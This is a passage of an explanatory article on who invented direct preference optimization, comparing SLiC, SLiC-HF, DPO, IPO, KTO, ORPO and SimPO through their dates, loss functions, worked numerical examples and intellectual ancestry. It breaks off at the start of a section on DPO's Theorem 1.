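# Who Invented Direct Preference Optimization: Priority among SLiC, DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

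## The shared problem, the dates, and what counts as being first

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), a group of six at Stanford University, introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. DPO is the best known of the direct alignment methods, which train a model on preference data by minimizing a penalty, or loss, computed on a fixed set of examples, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. Related methods include Google's sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC), its adaptation to human feedback (SLiC-HF), DeepMind's IPO, and the later KTO, ORPO and SimPO.

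The family is usually named after DPO, the Stanford method. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes its members as algorithms that operate like DPO, and concedes that his own more neutral label, "direct alignment algorithms", did not stick much. Yet Google researchers had posted SLiC-HF twelve days before DPO, and SLiC some eight months before DPO. Whether that makes Google the inventor depends on how much the methods have in common and on what "inventing" means.

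### Preference pairs and RLHF

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. For example, an annotator might read a long forum post and two summaries of it, then pick the better summary. We write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or to give consistent scores out of ten.

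RLHF uses these pairs in the second of its three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on example answers. The resulting SFT model follows instructions passably and is the starting point for the other two stages.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The annotators gave choices and no numbers, so the developers need an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

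$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so equal rewards give a probability of 50%, while a lead of 1 for $y_w$ gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Because only the difference between the rewards matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

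In the last stage the language model itself changes. It now bears the name "policy", written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake this tends to go wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and the policy can drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

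$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers sampled from the policy. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model therefore has about $2.3\beta$ subtracted from its reward. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase the reward.

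Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), who proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point to two approximations in this pipeline. It replaces comparisons between answers with a separate score for each answer, and it relies on a reward model fitted to collected data to judge the new kinds of answer the policy produces. They say DPO removes the separate reward model but still depends on the scores, while IPO aims to avoid both.

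### Why people wanted something simpler

Most of the trouble came from the PPO stage. A standard set-up holds four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. The policy must generate new text throughout training, and the results are sensitive to many settings.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many groups tried to reproduce this kind of training. By Lambert's account they were still struggling in May 2023, and most models described as "aligned" with human wishes had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ethayarajh, in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, an announcement for the company Contextual AI, attributed the difficulty to RLHF's many components. Ethayarajh was promoting a rival method, which may have coloured this judgement, but researchers at Google,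 who had ample computing power and expertise, had the same complaint. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) presented SLiC-HF as competitive with PPO on a summarisation task while being much simpler to implement, easier to tune and more computationally efficient. Twelve days later Rafailov and colleagues recommended DPO in very similar terms.

The original SLiC addressed a different problem. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2023) observed in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that language models often assign higher probability to worse text, so searching more widely for probable outputs can lower their quality. SLiC-HF was the first work in this line to use human preferences.

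### Log-probabilities and the two margins

A method that does without a reward model needs some other number with which to compare two answers. The direct alignment methods take it from the probability that the language model assigns to a whole answer. A model writes an answer $y$ as a sequence of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives each token a probability in light of the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

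$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have lower totals regardless of their quality. SimPO in particular is designed to correct this.

The likelihood margin is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer:

$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

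Replacing $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same quantity for the reference model, $m_{\text{ref}}$. The reference-corrected margin, $m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}$, measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer.

The two margins can have opposite signs. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −36, so that $m_{\text{ref}}$ is −9. After some training the policy gives them −42 and −38. Its likelihood margin is −4, so it still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability. Its reference-corrected margin is +5, because training has raised the likelihood margin from −9 to −4. A method based on the likelihood margin would treat this pair as needing more training, while one based on the reference-corrected margin might treat it as nearly done. SLiC-HF, DPO and IPO each turn a margin into a training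 penalty, and much of the argument over priority is about which margin they use and how much the shape of the penalty matters.

### The dates

The SLiC-HF team soon took up DPO too. All six members, with a seventh author, wrote *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024), which introduces a method called RSO and places SLiC and DPO in a common framework. Three more methods followed from other groups. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) uses single ratings instead of pairs, while *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) and *SimPO* (Meng et al., 2024) drop the reference model.

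All eight papers are on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers ahead of peer review. The dates below are the submission dates of each paper's first version. Readers could generally see a paper a day or so later, when arXiv next announced new papers.

| Method | Authors | Institution | First public date | Later venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | Zhao and colleagues | Google Research | 30 September 2022 | ICLR 2023 |
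| SLiC-HF | Zhao and colleagues | Google | 17 May 2023 | none listed |
| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | Stanford University | 29 May 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 |
| RSO | Liu and colleagues | Google Research and Google DeepMind | 13 September 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
| IPO | Azar and colleagues | Google DeepMind | 18 October 2023 | AISTATS 2024 |
| KTO | Ethayarajh and co-authors | Contextual AI and Stanford University | December 2023 (company report); 2 February 2024 (arXiv) | ICML 2024 |
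| ORPO | Hong and colleagues | KAIST, South Korea | 12 March 2024 | EMNLP 2024 |
| SimPO | Meng and co-authors | University of Virginia and Princeton University | 23 May 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |

The venues are all established conferences in machine learning, statistics or language processing. In the 2023 proceedings, SLiC appears in the spring and DPO in the winter. Conference dates alone are misleading, though, because SLiC-HF, the paper closest to DPO in both date and purpose, has no conference version.

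KTO needs two dates because Contextual AI released models trained with the method before the paper reached arXiv. In its documentation for one model, *archangel_kto_pythia6-9b*, the company asks users to cite a 2023 technical report, "Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)", by four of the KTO paper's five authors. The edit history of another, *archangel_sft-kto_llama7b*, has entries from 6 and 7 December 2023. The files may have become public after those edits, so an early December release is likely but not certain. The order of the table is the same either way, because IPO appeared in October 2023 and ORPO in March 2024.

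### What counts as being first

"Who was first?" combines three questions: who published first, whether the later group knew of the earlier work, and whether the two results are the same. The table covers only the first. DPO appeared twelve days after SLiC-HF, which is too short a time to conceive, test and write up such a method, so the Stanford group is very unlikely to have built it on SLiC-HF. The short gap doesn't rule out influence from the original SLiC, which had been public since the previous autumn. The dates also don't show whether SLiC-HF and DPO are the same method.

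These distinctions draw on the work of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who studied "multiples", similar discoveries made independently by different scientists. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that history records thousands of them. Some are nearly simultaneous, while in others a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years before. Merton considered multiples almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the same problem, as was the case for preference training in early 2023. Merton also described the "Matthew effect", named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which is the tendency of scientists who are already well known to receive more than their share of recognition. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) includes the case of the geneticists Richard Lewontin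 and John Hubby, who published two joint papers back to back in one journal issue. The paper with Lewontin, the better known of the two, as senior author received about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby as senior author received about 310. Researchers who cited Hubby's paper nearly always cited Lewontin's as well, but the reverse did not hold. Merton added that credit can be called skewed only where the contributions are identical or much the same. If SLiC-HF and DPO are different inventions, DPO may be more famous simply because it is better.

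In preference training, a method can be counted as an independent invention if its authors reached a result equivalent to an earlier one without using it. The evidence is the dates, the authors' account of how they reached the result, and the works cited in the first version of the paper. Later versions are less reliable because authors revise, and an acknowledgement in the current text may have been added long after the idea it concerns. KTO went through four versions between February and November 2024, and Meng and co-authors added discussion of length normalisation and KL regularisation to the third version of SimPO, more than five months after the first.

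A reformulation restates a known method in another form and leaves the training signal the same, or nearly so. One can test for this by writing both losses in terms of the margins and comparing their gradients, which determine how much each log-probability in a pair goes up or down. If the gradients match for every pair, only the derivation is new. A new derivation can be valuable because it may explain why a method works or when it will fail, but the credit for it is separate from the credit for the method.

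Extensions are easier to recognise because they openly start from an earlier method and change part of it. Azar and colleagues, for instance, discuss DPO by name in their abstract and treat it as a special case of a more general objective. How much the change matters still requires judgment. A paper can also fit more than one of these descriptions if it openly extends one method and, in doing so, arrives at something others had already published.

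The word "nearly" makes these definitions hard to apply. Two losses can raise and lower the probabilities of the same answers but differ in how strongly they do so, or in when they stop. We can work out the exact difference with calculus. Whether it is enough to make them separate methods depends partly on whether the models they produce behave differently, which we can only learn from controlled experiments.

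## Google's sequence-likelihood calibration: raising the better answer above the worse one

Models trained in the usual way assign probabilities that are a poor guide to the quality of a text, and SLiC was designed to fix this. A summarisation model usually learns from articles that each come with a single human-written summary. Training makes that summary more probable, but it doesn't directly compare two other summaries, one good and one poor. Zhao and colleagues described the resulting model as uncalibrated. In statistics, a forecaster is usually called calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues used the term more loosely, to mean that a model assigns higher probability to better texts.

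Beam search, a standard procedure for generating text, builds several candidates at once and keeps the most probable, so its output is worse when probability is a poor guide to quality. Developers had compensated by limiting the number of candidates, correcting the probabilities for length and blocking repeated phrases. SLiC was meant to make these workarounds unnecessary by adding a third stage of training after pretraining and fine-tuning.

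### Ranking candidates by their similarity to a reference text

In this stage, the fine-tuned model writes several candidate summaries for each article in its own training set. Each candidate is scored on its similarity to the human-written reference summary. The team had a reason to avoid the obvious choice for this score, ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases two texts share. They also used ROUGE to evaluate the finished models, and a model that trains on an imperfect measure can learn to exploit it.

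Zhao and colleagues instead compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. For every stretch of one, two, four or eight tokens in the candidate, they looked for the closest match in the reference text, and then did the same in the other direction. They averaged the matches to get the score, so a candidate could score well without using the same words as the reference. On four summarisation datasets, training with this score improved the average ROUGE result by 3.20%, almost as much as the 3.26% from training with ROUGE itself. The paper also lists as an advantage that the score needs no human feedback, but eight months later the same team replaced the score with human feedback.

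Training then continues until the order of the probabilities matches the order of the scores. The team tried four losses for this purpose:

| Loss | How it works | Gain over the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Takes two candidates and requires the better one to lead by a fixed amount | 4.27% |
| Margin | Does the same, but requires a larger lead when the similarity scores are further apart | 3.63% |
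| List-wise rank | Compares all the candidates and requires a larger lead when they are further apart in the ranking | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | Shifts probability towards candidates with higher scores, without forming pairs | 3.47% |

The rank loss did best, although it ignores how much better one candidate is than another. The paper takes this as a sign that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact scores. The evidence is thin, since the losses differ by less than one percentage point. Still, the result suited later work on human preferences, because a person who picks the better of two answers gives an order but no score.

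Comparisons alone could damage a model's writing, so the team added a regulariser, a second term that keeps the model near its starting point. One option was cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which keeps the human-written summary probable. The other was a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model's token probabilities along that summary. The two performed about equally well, with gains of 4.06% and 4.09%. The gain without a regulariser was still 3.48%, so most of the benefit came from the comparison.

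The recommended recipe combined the rank loss with the KL penalty. The penalty used a frozen copy of the starting model, as in RLHF. The rank loss compared candidates using the policy's own probabilities, without correcting for the frozen copy's probabilities.

A two-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe matched or exceeded the best published results on eight tasks, including summarisation, question answering and turning structured data into prose. The calibrated models also gained little from the old corrections. In one test, removing the length adjustment lowered the fine-tuned model's average result by about 5% and the calibrated model's by about 0.1%.

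### Putting human preference in place of similarity

Five of the six authors of SLiC went on to write SLiC-HF, with Tianqi Liu as the new member of the team. They kept the rank loss and changed the judge. In SLiC-HF the better answer is the one that a person prefers, or that a model trained on people's choices predicts they would prefer. For each pair, training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

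The first term is the calibration loss. In the notation of the previous section, it is $\max(0, \delta - m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta$ is the likelihood margin and $\delta$ is the lead that the preferred answer must reach. The second term is the cross-entropy regulariser, weighted by $\lambda$. Its $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference text, such as a human-written summary, and is unrelated to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. SLiC-HF in this form needs no reference model.

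Suppose $\delta$ is 1 and the policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −19.5. The likelihood margin is −0.5, so the rejected answer is about 1.6 times as probable as the preferred one, and the calibration loss is $1 - (-0.5) = 1.5$. Training raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. If they reach −19.6 and −20.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.5. At −19.4 and −20.4, the margin is 1, the preferred answer is about 2.7 times as probable, and the loss is zero. The calibration loss then has no further effect on this pair unless later training brings the margin below 1.

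This penalty is a hinge loss. It decreases linearly as the margin grows, until the margin reaches $\delta$, and is flat after that. Its gradient with respect to the two log-probabilities is therefore equally strong at margins of −0.5 and −50, and drops to zero at $\delta$.

The calibration loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities, so it would also reach zero if both answers became much less probable, for instance with log-probabilities of −30 and −31. The regulariser counters this drift by adding a penalty that grows as a good reference text becomes less probable. If that text has a log-probability of −25 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 2.5.

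Newer sources sometimes give a different formula under the same name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a "SLiC-HF loss" with the reference model inside the hinge, and implements it with the "hinge" option of the DPO trainer in TRL, a popular software library. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes SLiC as a hinge loss on normalised log-likelihoods, but the May 2023 formula does not normalise them.

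The change can greatly affect the loss on a single pair. The example from the previous section has a likelihood margin of −4 and a reference-corrected margin of +5. With $\delta$ at 1, the original calibration loss is 5. The guide's version multiplies the reference-corrected margin by $\beta$, which it sets to 0.1, so its loss is 0.5. Anyone who knows SLiC-HF only from current software will think it was originally closer to DPO than it was.

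### Direct training and sample-rank training

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of SLiC-HF that get their pairs from different sources. SLiC-HF-direct takes them from a dataset of human comparisons, using the summary the annotator chose as $y_w$ and the other as $y_l$. Training is much like ordinary fine-tuning. It needs no reward model or ranking model, and the policy generates no text during it.

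The annotators had made these comparisons for an earlier OpenAI project, on summaries written by OpenAI's models. SLiC-HF stresses in its abstract that such second-hand feedback was good enough. Human comparisons are expensive, so it helps if developers can reuse them instead of collecting new ones for every model.

SLiC-HF-sample-rank uses the human comparisons to train a ranking model, which takes a post and two summaries and predicts which summary a person would prefer. The SFT model then writes eight summaries for each of 123,169 posts. The ranking model compares these to select preferred and rejected summaries, and the policy trains on them with the same loss. Like RLHF, this version relies on a learned model of human preferences, but the ranking is finished before the policy's training begins.

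The ranking model compares two summaries directly, whereas an RLHF reward model scores each one separately. Zhao and colleagues offered two conjectures about why SLiC-HF worked well. Turning people's comparisons into separate scores may introduce noise, and PPO may suffer from errors in its value model, since judging a summary from its first few words would be hard for people too.

The savings in computing are easier to establish. In OpenAI's set-up, PPO used four networks of the same size. SLiC-HF needs only the policy during training, so its model weights take up a quarter of the memory. Sample-rank generates about as many summaries as PPO, but they all come from a fixed SFT model, so many machines can generate them at once. PPO's policy changes after every batch, so the next batch has to wait for the update.

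SLiC-HF-direct is the more important version for the question of priority because it trains a language model on human preference pairs without reinforcement learning or a separate model to score responses. These features also made Stanford's DPO attractive.

### Results on Reddit posts

The experiments used the TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts with short summaries by the posters. The main measure was the ranker win rate, the share of cases in which a trained ranking model ranked the policy's summary above the human-written one. An SFT model with 770 million parameters had a win rate of 44.96%. SLiC-HF-direct raised it to 82.92%, and the best sample-rank variant to 86.21%.

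Starting from a larger model also helped. At 11 billion parameters, the SFT model reached 62.34%, and sample-rank training raised that to 96.10%. The small model trained with SLiC-HF did better than a model 14 times its size that had only been fine-tuned. Generating 64 candidates per post instead of eight made almost no difference.

The win rate nearly doubled under sample-rank training, but the small model's ROUGE scores fell slightly. The summaries people are likely to prefer are evidently not those that most resemble the reference text, which is a reason to replace the similarity score used in 2022 with human preference.

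The ranker win rate favors sample-rank because a ranking model also selected its training pairs, so its lead of about three points over direct training is weak evidence that it is better. A more worrying sign for the direct version was that its summaries kept getting longer during training. One possible explanation is that the loss adjusts the probabilities of summaries that other models wrote, which may do little to control the summaries that the policy itself tends to write.

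Human judges preferred SLiC-HF's summary in 66% of cases and that of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, in 34%. Length may again explain some of SLiC-HF's lead. Sample-rank training had increased the small model's average summary from about 24 words to 38, and a longer summary can win simply by covering more of the post. All of this evidence comes from one summarisation task, and the paper leaves other uses to future work.

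### Where the idea came from

Neither Google paper claims to have invented comparing whole texts by their probabilities. The 2022 paper presents the calibration stage, the similarity score and the improved results as its contributions, and credits two of its four losses to earlier work. The 2023 paper presents its contributions as applying calibration to human preferences, reusing feedback collected for another model, and needing less computation than PPO.

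The oldest of the credited works, *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017), came from Facebook. It applied hinge losses, long used with simpler models, to neural networks for translation and summarisation. The network generated a set of candidate translations, and the best was the one with the highest BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The loss penalised the network unless it scored the best candidate above the others by a margin that grew with the difference in BLEU. Edunov and colleagues also combined this loss with ordinary token-by-token training and tried generating all the candidates in advance, as SLiC later did.

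They also ran into the drift described above. When they added the human translation to the candidates, the model could learn to give nearly everything a low probability while keeping the human translation slightly more likely than the rest. Google's SLiC paper borrows its expected-reward loss from Edunov and colleagues and acknowledges early discussions with one of them, David Grangier.

Unlikelihood training contributed a different idea, training a model on what it should not write. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. In one of their tests, 43% of the short word sequences in a standard model's output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token $c$ they added the penalty $-\log(1-p(c))$, which is about 2.3 when the model gives the token a probability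 of 90% and about 0.1 at 10%.

They described one variant as "sequence-level", but it applies the same penalty to single tokens inside repeated phrases that the model has generated. It doesn't compare one text with another or use human preferences. Unlikelihood training therefore resembles SLiC-HF only in lowering the probability of unwanted text, and SLiC-HF doesn't cite it.

In November 2022, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues at Meta brought human judgement into this kind of training with *The CRINGE Loss*. They used responses that people had marked as bad, for instance because they were toxic or contradicted something said earlier. Their loss compares each token of a bad response with a more suitable token drawn from the model's own top predictions. The method thus trained a language model directly on human-labelled failures, without reinforcement learning, six months before SLiC-HF and DPO.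 But Adolphs and colleagues expressly left out ranked answers, so it does not use preference pairs.

SLiC's closest ancestor is BRIO, a summarisation method from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) at Yale and Carnegie Mellon. They found that a standard summarisation model gave the better of two of its own summaries the higher probability only 54.8% of the time. BRIO ranks a model's candidate summaries by ROUGE and trains the model with the list-wise loss that SLiC later tested, together with cross-entropy on the human-written summary. It divides each log-probability by a power of the summary's length so that long summaries aren't at a disadvantage. After training, the better summary had the higher probability 79.6% of the time.

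SLiC kept this plan but replaced ROUGE with the hidden-state score, used single pairs instead of whole rankings, dropped the adjustment for length and added the KL option. Zhao and colleagues cite BRIO throughout and describe their approach as related to it, which makes SLiC an extension. The improvement was modest, at least on news summaries. On the CNN/DailyMail dataset, SLiC scored 47.97 on one version of ROUGE and BRIO scored 47.78, although SLiC's model had about six times as many parameters. SLiC-HF made a more substantial change to BRIO's method by replacing resemblance to a reference text with human preference.

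Another group had taken nearly the same step a month earlier. In April 2023 Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, adapted BRIO's loss to chatbots that should be helpful and harmless. Working at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, they collected several answers to each question, from the model itself, from other models or from people, and had a reward model score them. RRHF uses the average log-probability per token, $p$, and for each pair of answers adds the penalty

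$$\max(0,\; p_{\text{worse}} - p_{\text{better}})$$

RRHF drops the lead that BRIO and SLiC-HF require, so its penalty disappears as soon as the better answer is ahead. The rest of the loss is a cross-entropy term on the highest-scoring answer. Human judges found RRHF about as good as PPO, with 28 wins, 20 losses and 52 ties.

In one side experiment, which resembles SLiC-HF-direct, they trained only on the two answers that the dataset supplied for each question. This lowered the average reward of one of their models, Alpaca, from −1.18 to −1.31. When the training set also included answers that Alpaca had generated, the average rose to −1.02. The same reward model scored both the training answers and the trained model's answers, but the pattern fits the trouble that SLiC-HF-direct had with second-hand summaries.

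Yuan and colleagues also pointed out that a model trained this way can serve as a reward model, since its log-probabilities rank answers. In their test, it agreed with the human choice 61.75% of the time, compared with 45% for the untrained model and 68.49% for the real reward model. BRIO had made a similar point about judging summaries, and Stanford's DPO soon gave the idea a mathematical derivation.

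The first version of RRHF cites BRIO but not SLiC, and SLiC-HF cites BRIO but not RRHF. The two groups seem to have independently found similar ways to apply BRIO's loss to preference training. SLiC-HF kept the required lead that RRHF had dropped, and added a direct comparison with OpenAI's PPO model. Yuan and colleagues mentioned that people could score the answers but relied on a reward model in their preference experiments, whereas SLiC-HF-direct used people's own choices between two whole answers directly in the loss.

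## Stanford's DPO: writing the reward in terms of the language model

Yuan and colleagues had found by experiment that a model trained on rankings could also serve as a rough reward model. Rafailov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by algebra. They derived an equation for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective under any given reward, then solved it for the reward. This gave them a formula for the reward that a language model implies. Fitting this implied reward to preference pairs trains the language model itself, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor the PPO stage.

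### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is the average reward of the policy's answers, minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose that the policy could be any probability distribution over answers, whether or not a neural network could represent it. The best choice is then

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

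This takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of all these products, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, use the formula to replace $r$ in the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

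The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

In a toy case with only two answers, A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The products are $0.5e \approx 1.359$ for A and $0.5$ for B, so $Z$ is about 1.859, and the best policy gives A about 73.1% and B about 26.9%. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty is weaker and A's share rises to 88.1%.

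Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. PPO avoids computing the sum by moving towards the best policy through trial and error.

Rafailov and colleagues present the closed form as prior work in the DPO paper and cite four sources for it. The earliest is a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on reward-weighted regression, a way of learning to control robots. Peng and colleagues developed this into advantage-weighted regression in 2019. The other two papers, by Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Go and colleagues (2023), are about fine-tuning language models. The DPO paper cites these two again when it says that estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, so language-model researchers already knew both the formula and why it was hard to use.

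### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi_r(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last two terms in the bracket make up the log-ratio, the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. In the toy case, A's log-ratio is $\log(0.731/0.5) \approx 0.380$ and B's is $\log(0.269/0.5) \approx -0.620$. Adding $\log Z \approx 0.620$ to each recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

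$Z(x)$ is still there, but it now stands alone in a term that depends on the prompt and is the same for every answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt, so the term disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

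The two log-ratios in the toy case differ by $0.380 - (-0.620) = 1$, which equals the difference between the rewards and can be computed without $Z$. $Z$ cancels only if both answers belong to the same prompt. It also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several answers, and the DPO paper gives a version of the loss for that model.

### The loss, worked through on one pair

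The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$ and adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In terms of the two margins, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

This is the logistic loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, except that $\beta$ times the reference-corrected margin replaces the difference in rewards. The method needs two networks, the policy and the frozen reference model, and the policy generates no text during training.

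For the pair from the first section, the reference model gives log-probabilities of −45 (preferred) and −36 (rejected). The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the reference-corrected margin is 0. The implied probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is therefore 50%, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Every pair starts at this loss, however unlikely its preferred answer was. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −44 and −37, the likelihood margin rises from −9 to −7, so the reference-corrected margin is 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implied probability is then $\sigma(0.2) \approx 55\%$ and the loss is 0.598.

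| Reference-corrected margin | Implied probability of the human choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 26.9% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The table keeps $\beta$ at 0.1. Its last column comes from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

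Each update pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pushes. It is close to 1 when the implied reward ranks the two answers wrongly by a wide gap, and it fades towards zero as the ranking becomes right. The reference model is frozen and has no gradient of its own, so it affects training only through this weight. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with the two answers swapped, which would make it largest for pairs already in the right order. The formula in the main text is correct, and Lambert derives the same one.)

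$\beta$ determines how far the policy must move to account for a preference. An implied probability of 90% requires a reference-corrected margin of about 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point, as it does in RLHF.

The DPO loss, like SLiC-HF's calibration loss, can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the example, log-probabilities of −47 and −40 would give the same loss of 0.598. Lambert shows this happening when a small model, Olmo 1B, is trained. The gap between the answers widened while the preferred answer's log-probability fell.

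Rafailov and colleagues stress the importance of the weight and report that a naive version without it can make the model degenerate. They tested a baseline that raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ with the same weight for every pair. On Reddit posts it produced summaries that consisted largely of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. They call this baseline unlikelihood training, but it is cruder than the method of Welleck and colleagues, whose penalty levels off as an unwanted token becomes improbable. The baseline instead lowers a log-probability, which can fall without limit. It also has no reference model or regulariser, so its collapse doesn't show that the weight in particular prevents degeneration.

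### What Theorem 1 guarantees

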